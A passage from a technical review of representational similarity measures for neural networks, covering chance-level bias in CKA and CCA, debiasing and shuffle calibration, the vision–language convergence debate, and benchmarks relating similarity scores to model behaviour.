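| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

On the convolutional networks, the result looks decisive. SVCCA and PWCCA did no better than guessing among the nine layers, which would be right about 11% of the time, and mean CCA did considerably worse. A method can only do worse than chance if something consistently biases it toward the wrong answer. The cause is probably the difference in layer width. The early layers of these networks have many more activations than the later ones, and a wider layer offers more directions in which to find a good correlation, so a narrow layer may match a wide one better than its own counterpart.

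Accuracy also depended on normalization and bandwidth. Without its normalizing denominator, linear CKA found the right layer only 22.2% of the time. RBF CKA's accuracy fell to 80.6% with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance.

The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every measure beat the 8% expected from guessing among 12 sublayers, usually by a wide margin, and at one of the four points PWCCA found 96.1% of the matches against 86.0% for linear CKA. Only linear regression did poorly, falling to 36.9% after the step that adds a sublayer's input back to its output. All sublayers of a Transformer have the same width, and the test used 75,804 words and word pieces as inputs, so the conditions that had hurt CCA were mostly absent. CCA's failure in the wide, unequally sized layers of the convolutional networks therefore doesn't show that it is a poor measure everywhere.

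The Transformers also show how invariance matters in practice. Two of the four recording points lie just before and just after a step that multiplies each neuron by its own learned constant. This step is an invertible linear transformation, so it doesn't affect CCA, and mean CCA found 85.3% of the matches at both points. Linear CKA found 78.6% before the step and 95.6% after it. After the step, linear CKA also showed that the two alternating kinds of sublayer in a Transformer resemble their own kind more than the other. This pattern was consistent across the networks, but CCA didn't detect it at that point because the pattern depends on how strongly each neuron responds.

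However, the test only checks whether a measure can distinguish layers at different depths in networks that have all learned the same task. A measure could pass by detecting a few strong directions that change steadily from layer to layer, while detecting little else about what the layers contain.

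## When do unrelated representations get a high score?

A similarity measure can identify the corresponding layer in a related network and still give a high score to unrelated layers. For example, two tables of random numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 8,000 columns, can represent two networks' responses to the same 1,000 photographs. Their linear CKA is about 0.89. With 1,000 columns each it is about 0.5, and with 100 it is about 0.09.

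### Where the chance score comes from

Suppose every activation in $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, and both layers have $D$ neurons and $N$ inputs. Linear CKA compares the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation pattern with itself. This is a sum of $D$ squares, so it is close to $D$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $D$ products that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt D$.

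Now multiply the two tables entry by entry. Each of the $N$ diagonal positions contributes about $D^2$, while the products off the diagonal cancel on average. The normalizing denominator includes everything, because squares can't cancel. It is about $ND^2$ from the diagonal plus $N(N-1)D$ from the rest. Therefore

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{ND^2}{ND^2+N(N-1)D}=\frac{D}{D+N-1}\approx\frac{g}{1+g},\qquad g=\frac{D}{N}$$

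Subtracting each neuron's mean hardly changes this when $N$ is large. If the layers have different widths, the same reasoning gives $1/\sqrt{(1+N/D_X)(1+N/D_Y)}$.

The whole chance score comes from the diagonals, because every input resembles itself in any network and CKA counts this as agreement. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the diagonal entries are about 1,000 and the others are typically about 32, but the others are 999 times as numerous. Each group therefore contributes half of the sum of squared entries in each table, which is why the score is 0.5.

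Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the number of neurons overstates how many directions matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of the rows:

$$\mathbb E[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{N-1},\qquad \text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the layer's $i$-th principal direction, and PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. PR equals 50 if the layer's variance is spread equally over 50 directions and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

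The layers $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ from the four-photograph example each have variances of 36 and 4, so each has a participation ratio of $1600/1312\approx1.22$, and their average shuffled CKA is $1.22/3\approx0.41$. Their actual CKA is 0.99, but one shuffle in three scores at least as high, so with only four photographs this score is no evidence that the two layers are related.

The other measures vary in how they respond to width. Gröger and colleagues generated independent random representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Scores based on Procrustes distance rose with width, as CKA did. PWCCA approached its maximum once there were as many neurons as inputs. Mean CCA peaked at that point and then fell, while SVCCA hardly changed, because its first step reduces both layers to a few directions. RSA stayed near zero because it leaves out the diagonal of the distance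 matrices and its correlation subtracts the average distance before comparing.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does have a chance level, but we can read it off without knowing anything about the networks. Pick one photograph. Each network selects $k$ neighbours from the other $N-1$ photographs. If the selections are unrelated, any neighbour in the first network has a probability of $k/(N-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the second, so the expected overlap is

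$$\mathbb E[\text{mNN}_k]=\frac{k}{N-1}$$

With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is just under 0.01, whether the layers have 100 neurons or 8,000. It can be large when there are few inputs. For the four photographs with $k=2$, it is 0.67, so the overlap of 0.5 between $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ was below chance.

Width also inflates CKA when two layers really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider pairs of Gaussian layers in which part of each neuron's response is a signal common to both layers and the rest is independent noise. Let $t$ be the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. Counting the entries as before, the off-diagonal products no longer cancel, and the score from $N$ inputs is approximately

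$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{g+t}{g+1}$$

If the true value $t$ is 0.25, the measured value is about 0.63 at $g=1$ and 0.92 at $g=8$. Subtracting the chance level $g/(1+g)$ leaves $t/(1+g)$, which still shrinks as the layers get wider. Dividing this difference by its largest possible value, $1-g/(1+g)$, gives exactly $t$.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the problem, one remedy is to leave them out. Centering complicates this, because the row and column means that it subtracts include the diagonal entries. Song and colleagues worked out the correction years before CKA reached neural networks, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their paper. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. Then compute

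$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{N-2}\right]$$

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The first term in the brackets adds up the products for all pairs of different inputs. The other two do the centering, and their coefficients make $H$ correct on average over random samples of inputs. Unlike the usual score, debiased CKA can be negative. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero and its mean square is $2/(N(N-3))$, so with 1,024 inputs, chance typically moves the score only about 0.0014 from zero.

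The correction matters most where inputs are scarce, as in brain recordings. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers with recordings from people looking at photographs. They used functional MRI responses to 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) for 1,854. For each comparison they ran two controls, one replacing the brain data with random numbers and the other shuffling its order.

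The usual CKA was high for random numbers. Shuffling the recordings did not change it for MEG, and for MRI the correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for random numbers and for shuffled recordings. With the recordings in the correct order, it was small but positive for MRI and detected no similarity for MEG. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. The average number of recording points per brain area ranged from 112 to 997, so the usual CKA had a different chance level for each area.

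Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled brain data and random numbers of the same size gave different scores, and they suggested that the usual CKA is sensitive to some general structure of brain activity. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the shuffled average. Brain responses vary mainly along a few directions, so they have a lower effective dimension than random numbers, and therefore a lower chance score.

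They also concluded that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, dispute this. Debiased CKA corrects for having seen only some of the possible inputs. It is zero for random matrices because their true similarity is zero, and the usual score would also fall to zero there with enough inputs. When two populations really are similar and we record only some of their neurons, debiased CKA comes out too low. For neurons with equal variance, the expected score is approximately

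$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}\approx\frac{\text{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{D_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{D_Y}\right)}}$$

where $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations, and $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the numbers of neurons in the samples. If two identical populations have an effective dimension of 300 and we record 200 neurons from each, the expected score is 0.40 instead of 1.

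Chun and colleagues confirmed the effect in recordings from two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region into two separate sets, which should match perfectly on average, but both the usual and the debiased CKA fell well short of 1. Their own estimator, which also avoids using a neuron twice, came close to 1 even with few electrodes. This error matters less when comparing two artificial networks, because researchers can normally record every neuron. It matters again if we treat a finite layer as a sample from a much wider one, as theories of random networks often do.

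### The best of many layer pairs

Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers raises chance scores further, especially for deep models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

If chance scores have a common mean $\mu$ and a spread of about $\sigma$, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\max]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

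for some constant $C$. The scores don't need to be independent. They demonstrated the effect on artificial models whose layers were independent random matrices with eight times as many neurons as inputs. The highest CKA was systematically larger with 128 layers per model than with 2.

The last term of the bound contains the square root of a logarithm, so it grows only by a factor of 2.6 between those two depths, while the number of pairs rises from 4 to 16,384. For debiased CKA with 1,024 inputs and independent, roughly Gaussian chance scores, searching all 16,384 pairs would add about 0.005 to the score. With the usual CKA, searching real layers can raise the score more, because the chance level differs from layer to layer. A wide layer of high effective dimension can get the highest score without resembling any layer it is compared with, and larger models tend to be both deeper and wider.

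### Calibration by shuffling, step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and search together by comparing the reported number with the number recomputed after shuffling. For two models $A$ and $B$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the similarity of every layer of $A$ with every layer of $B$ and take the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw one random reordering of the inputs and apply it to all layers of $B$. Recompute every layer pair and take the highest score again.
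3. Repeat the second step $K$ times, with a new reordering each time. The paper recommends at least 200.
4. Sort the real score together with the $K$ shuffled ones. The threshold $\tau$ is the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

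$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.90 with a threshold of 0.88, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.33, so the narrow pair now ranks higher. The division in the last step is the same one that recovered the true value $t$ in the Gaussian example, except that it uses the threshold instead of the average shuffled score, and the two differ slightly.

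All layers of $B$ need the same reordering because layers of one model resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy that resemblance and change how high the best score tends to be by chance. Calibrating each layer pair first and then picking the highest doesn't work either, because at a level of 5%, about 7 of 144 unrelated pairs pass their own thresholds, and the pair picked will be one of them.

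If the models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time, whatever the measure or the distribution of the activations. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the photographs come in groups, such as several views of each object, the reordering has to preserve the groups.

On real image networks, the correction grew with width. Gröger and colleagues compared models within two families, whose members differed mainly in width, on the same 1,024 images. The threshold for linear CKA correlated at 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers. On artificial data, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA, but calibration also works for measures that have no debiasing formula.

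### Do vision and language models still converge?

Gröger and colleagues re-tested the convergence hypothesis of Huh and colleagues on 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia, using 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five. Across the resulting 204 model pairs, the ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For isotropic Gaussian data, those ratios correspond to chance CKA scores from 0.16 to 0.89, but chance scores for real layers are lower because their effective dimension is lower.

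They took the score of the best layer pair for each pair of models, then measured how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' capability, as ranked by language performance.

| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
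| Nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Nearest-neighbour agreement kept its trend, while the measures that use all distances lost much or all of theirs. The trend in linear CKA weakened but did not disappear, with a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs remained significantly similar by both CKA and nearest neighbours, most with $p\approx0.002$, the lowest value that 500 shuffles allow. Vision and language models share some global structure, and the dispute is over whether it increases with capability.

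Gröger and colleagues also varied the bandwidth of RBF CKA. With a very narrow kernel, which makes the score depend on exact distances between close neighbours, raw scores were near 1, but most were indistinguishable from chance after calibration. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how close they were. Comparing video models with the same language models gave a similar split, with a clear nearest-neighbour trend only for the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

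The result for debiased CKA is puzzling. The measure's average chance score is zero for every layer pair, and with 1,024 inputs its chance scores fluctuate by about 0.001, so the thresholds should be small and similar for all models. Subtracting them should barely change a correlation of 0.65, unless the language models' scores were almost equal.

### Objections to the re-test

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold for a best-layer score tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level. If the best match is in a different pair with a much lower chance level, the calibration subtracts too much. Suppose the best score rises from 0.60 for a small language model to 0.70 for a large one, while the highest chance level among their layer pairs rises from 0.30 to 0.55. The calibrated score then falls from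 0.43 to 0.33, even if the best-matching layers have become more alike.

This seems to happen in practice. For the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and the paper could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. When the paper calibrated CKA at a layer chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. Nearest-neighbour overlap does not have this problem because its chance level is $k/(N-1)$ for every layer pair. Some of the contrast between local and global measures may therefore come from the calibration procedure.

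Despite this objection, a best-layer score above the significance threshold is still evidence that the two models are related. But how far the score exceeds the threshold is a poor guide to whether one pair of models is more alike than another. It is not settled whether the global structure of representations converges.

*Back into Plato's Cave* challenged the surviving nearest-neighbour trend, reporting that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger collections, up to a million image–caption pairs, unless $k$ grows in proportion. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this to scale. A photograph's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among a million photographs than among a thousand, so the same $k$ tests for finer agreement. You et al. (2026) argued that global structure does converge, using minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs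 with the smallest possible total length of links. But such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. The tree measure therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures based on covariance cannot determine which of several co-occurring things a network represents. No calibration can fix this. If dogs usually appear on grass, two networks may get a high similarity score on a set of photographs because both respond to dogs, or because one responds to dogs and the other to grass.

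### Untrained networks pass the test too

A score higher than those from shuffled data shows that two networks are related, but not necessarily because of training. Even two untrained networks are related, because they receive the same photographs.

A single random linear layer is enough to show this. Let $A$ be the matrix of inputs, with one row per photograph, and let $W$ be a matrix of independent random weights with variance 1 and $D$ columns, one per neuron. The layer's activations are $X=AW$, and its table of dot products is

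$$XX^\top=A\,WW^\top A^\top\approx D\,AA^\top$$

because $WW^\top/D$ approaches the identity matrix as $D$ grows. A second layer with different random weights gives nearly the same table. Both are copies of the similarities among the inputs, so their CKA approaches 1. This is also the example on which Chun and colleagues tested their estimator, and they take the true CKA to be exactly 1.

Gröger and colleagues ran a similar experiment but described the networks as unrelated. They sent the same Gaussian inputs through two independent random networks and reported that the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Chun and colleagues' formula suggests that this can't hold in general. For linear layers and inputs that vary equally in 300 directions, the expected debiased CKA is 0.40 with 200 neurons per layer and 0.87 with 2,000. It comes close to zero only when the inputs vary in far more directions than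 there are neurons. Photographs don't meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a few directions account for much of the variance. In the comparison by Mahner and colleagues, the similarity between untrained image networks was far above the shuffled level.

Even an untrained network can therefore have a calibrated similarity to a trained one that is well above zero, with $p=0.002$. Adding photographs or shuffles only strengthens the evidence that the two are related.

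## Does a high score mean that two networks do the same thing?

A score well above chance shows that two networks' representations are related, but the networks can still behave differently. "Doing the same thing" could mean giving the same outputs, performing equally well on unfamiliar inputs, or holding information in a form that a later layer can use. Researchers usually test the last of these with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network is left unchanged.

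### What the scores imply about decoding

Linear probes and similarity scores are more closely connected than they look. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive CKA from prediction tasks. Let $z$ be a list of targets, one number for each of the $N$ inputs. For layer $X$, choose the weights $w$ that make the readout $Xw$ match $z$ as well as possible, with a penalty set by a matrix $G$:

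$$\max_w\ \frac1N z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top Gw\quad\Rightarrow\quad Xw^*=\frac1N XG^{-1}X^\top z$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix, the penalty falls on large weights and the readout is $XX^\top z/N$. Do the same for layer $Y$, with weights $v$, and take the dot product of the two readouts. Its average over random targets, whose entries are uncorrelated and have unit variance, is

$$\mathbb E\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=\frac1{N^2}\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$$

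Normalizing this gives linear CKA. If we penalize the size of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights ($G=C_{XX}$), the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation.

CKA is therefore an average over all possible tasks, and the task we care about may be an exception. The layers $[3a,b]$ and $[3a,c]$ from the four-photograph example have a CKA of 0.99. Their readouts agree perfectly when the target is species, but when the target is colour, the first layer predicts it perfectly and no linear readout of the second does better than guessing. Colour barely affects the average because its signal is weak, and a weak signal produces a small readout when large weights are penalised. Harvey and colleagues show how to use the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the two similarity tables to find the task on which two layers agree least. In this example the lowest agreement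 is zero, and colour is one of the tasks with that value.

A small Procrustes distance is a stronger guarantee. Harvey and colleagues prove that, for suitably normalized layers, a small distance implies a small average difference between readouts. The reverse doesn't hold when the layers differ in many directions. If the difference has a participation ratio of 100, two layers can be at the maximum Procrustes distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ while their readouts differ by only 0.2 (root mean square).

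### Moving points without changing the answer

CKA can also be low when two layers support exactly the same classification. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyse what happens when some of the points in a representation move together. Take a copy of $X$, leave a share $\rho$ of the inputs where they are (call this set $S$), and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

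$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}_X}$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average activation pattern of the inputs that stayed and $\text{PR}_X$ is the participation ratio of the original layer. For large $c$, nearly all the variance in the copy separates the inputs that moved from those that didn't, so CKA measures how much of the original layer's variance follows the same division.

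Suppose that the layer is $[3a,b]$ and the next layer uses only the second neuron, to tell black animals from white ones. Let the first neuron's response to the white cat grow without limit. The classification by colour doesn't change, but CKA with the original layer falls towards 0.37. If the neuron's responses to both cats grow together, CKA stays at about 0.99, because species already dominated the layer. With more inputs, a single outlier can lower CKA much further. For 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, CKA falls towards about 0.0007.

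The same thing can happen to a whole class. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and points that move parallel to this boundary stay on the same side and at the same distance from it. Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cube in a random direction without changing the arrangement of points within either cube. Linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except with a narrow bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where it did not change.

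They then moved the representations of one class of images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, parallel to a linear classifier's boundaries. CKA dropped to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when the distance was very large.

These changes were made by hand. To see whether a working network could have almost any pattern of CKA scores, Davari and colleagues trained a network further to keep its original outputs while bringing the CKA between every pair of its layers close to chosen values. Whenever accuracy fell too far, the procedure put less weight on the CKA goal. Accuracies are for the CIFAR-10 test set, in percent. The RBF bandwidth is 0.8 times the median distance.

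| Target for the CKA scores | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, RBF CKA | Small vision Transformer, linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| Raise first layer with last | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Raise all pairs | 85.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Lower all pairs | 85.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

They even produced tables of scores that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. On noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, the convolutional networks altered with linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the original. Lowering the scores sometimes reduced performance more. The Transformer lost 3.5 points, and the convolutional network lost 4.2 when the RBF bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance.

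The researchers plotted the last hidden layer of one altered network and found that training had moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest. They had not specified this movement, but it is the kind that the theorem describes.

High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels with one that had memorized random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers had fairly high CKA, but their filters looked completely different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful. As the earlier comparison with raw pixels suggested, early layers can be similar mainly because the networks receive the same images.

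CKA correctly detected that the points in the altered networks had moved, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks' behaviour had changed too. Davari and colleagues accept that such movements never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded pretrained models. These are also models that someone might study to learn about their training data.

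### A few inputs can decide the score

Ordinary training can produce outliers. In very wide or deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers often look nearly identical under CKA, a pattern called a block structure. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this pattern to a small group of images.

When two layers are in the same block, one principal component accounts for most of the variance in each, so the CKA between them is close to the squared cosine between their first components. Most images have a small value on this component, but a few have values orders of magnitude above the median. If 1% of inputs have activations thirty times as large as the others, they account for about 90% of the sum of squares, and CKA gives strong directions even more weight than their share of that sum.

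In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds. They had white backgrounds in another network that differed only in its random seed (the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training images). Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network, as did plain white images in the second. When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block structure disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

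So a high CKA between two layers of such a network may mean only that both respond strongly to blue backgrounds. Two networks may also have a low CKA because one responds strongly to blue and the other to white, even if they treat the remaining 90% of images alike. An easy check is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations.

Networks also don't need the dominant direction to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of the layer's variance. This removed the block structure without reducing accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly. Their networks were large relative to their training sets, so the effect may be weaker in models trained on far more data.

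### Testing measures against behaviour

Examples like these show that a measure can fail, but not how often it fails or whether another measure would do better. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging measures like medical tests, by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

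They began with two informal tests on BERT, a Transformer language model. To test specificity, they compared networks trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own, so changing the seed affected the measured distance more than a large change in depth did. With CKA, they could distinguish layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. With Procrustes distance, they could do so only for layers four or five steps apart.

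To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear probe could still classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy was 80% on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detected once it changed the score more than a change of random seed did. PWCCA detected the deletion when about 55% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy was 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA at 97%, when accuracy was 63%.

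Ding and colleagues then turned this into a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, depth or the number of deleted components.
2. Measure a behaviour $f$ for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe.
3. Take the representation $A$ with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. For every other representation $B$, compute the difference in behaviour $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance between $A$ and $B$ by the measure under test.
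5. Report the rank correlation between the two.

The table gives Spearman correlations. In the first five rows, the behaviour is a probe's accuracy. In the other four, it is a whole network's accuracy on data unlike its training data, and the correlations are averages over the layers that supplied the representations.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language: seed and depth | Probe, matching answers to questions | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
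| Language: seed and depth | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Language: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Images: seed and depth | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Images: seed and depth | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Language: fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Language: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
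| Language: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Images: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no values for images because the image networks' layers had more neurons than there were inputs. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it was close to the best in most tests, whereas CKA and PWCCA each had a clear weakness. But Procrustes has only a small lead. The language averages are 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

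The row on word overlap is the most surprising. These networks had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but on pairs that share many words without one following from the other, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference from ordinary sentences alone. The first informal test was therefore partly unfair, because Ding and colleagues had treated any response to the random seed as a fault, but some seeds do change behaviour. PWCCA, which had failed that test, tracked this change best.

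All the measures did poorly on the last three rows. If two networks have similar representations of familiar inputs, we can't conclude that they will handle unfamiliar ones equally well.

### The ReSi benchmark

The tests by Ding and colleagues compare accuracies, but two networks can both be 90% accurate and make different mistakes. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that also compares individual predictions. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

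Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in predictions between networks that differ only in their seed. For three others, the researchers trained groups of networks that differed in how many training labels were random, how much the training data was altered, or how reliably an artificial cue gave away the correct label. A measure should give higher scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether nearby layers score higher than distant ones.

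The next table shows two of the tests for one architecture and dataset in each domain. For predictions, the numbers are rank correlations between differences in representation and differences in output probabilities. For the artificial cue, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. Jaccard similarity is a nearest-neighbour measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that are neighbours in either network.

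| Measure | Predictions: graphs | Predictions: text | Predictions: images | Cue: graphs | Cue: text | Cue: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Nearly every common measure distinguished the image networks that had relied on the cue from those that had not. For BERT, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. Two language models can therefore score as similar even though one has learned to classify sentiment and the other mostly relies on a planted marker.

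Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity, which few studies use, ranked first for images. Small changes to a measure can also affect its results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size, but on graphs their correlations with differences in predictions were 0.63 and −0.18.

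Individual numbers in ReSi should be read with some caution. The tests on predictions use ten networks per setting, which gives only 45 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. All the tests except the one on layer order use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also point out that they can't fully control what a network learns, so networks in the same group may still work differently inside. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) applies ReSi to new measures that compare all the layers of two networks at once, and likewise describes the performance of similarity measures as very task-dependent.

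### Which differences should count?

Similarity measures can still be useful, but they suit different questions because each one ignores different changes. If we want to know whether a later layer could extract the same information from two representations, stretching shouldn't matter, so CCA or linear regression is suitable, provided that there are many more inputs than neurons. For this question, a drop in CKA may be a false alarm. If we want to know whether two networks would learn in the same way from further training, the relative strength of signals does matter, and CCA discards it. If we want to know which inputs two networks treat as alike, nearest neighbours are the obvious choice.

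Klabunde and colleagues draw the same conclusion from ReSi and recommend choosing a measure to suit the task. Davari and colleagues suggest using several measures and saying which notion of similarity each one captures.

This reply defends the measures only when we know which differences matter and have a measure that can detect them. On the numerical reasoning test, none of Procrustes distance, CKA and PWCCA tracked the difference in behaviour. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not know in advance that the relevant difference is background colour or a planted marker.

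### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Cut network $f$ after layer $l$ and network $g$ after layer $m$, and connect the first part of $f$ to the last part of $g$ with a small trainable layer $T$, the stitch:

$$h=g_{>m}\circ T\circ f_{\le l}$$

Only the stitch is trained, and the accuracy of $h$ measures similarity. For convolutional networks, $T$ usually recombines the filters at each position in the image. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that stitching takes more computation than a similarity score, and that the result can vary because training the stitch involves randomness.

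Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to compare networks of the same architecture in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues extended the method to layers of different shapes in *Model Stitching* (2023). They found that in small residual networks, stitching a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another could still give high accuracy. The two layers do different things, so the stitch was probably not reproducing the activations that the second network normally receives at that position. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it produced a different pattern of activations that happened to lead to the right answers.

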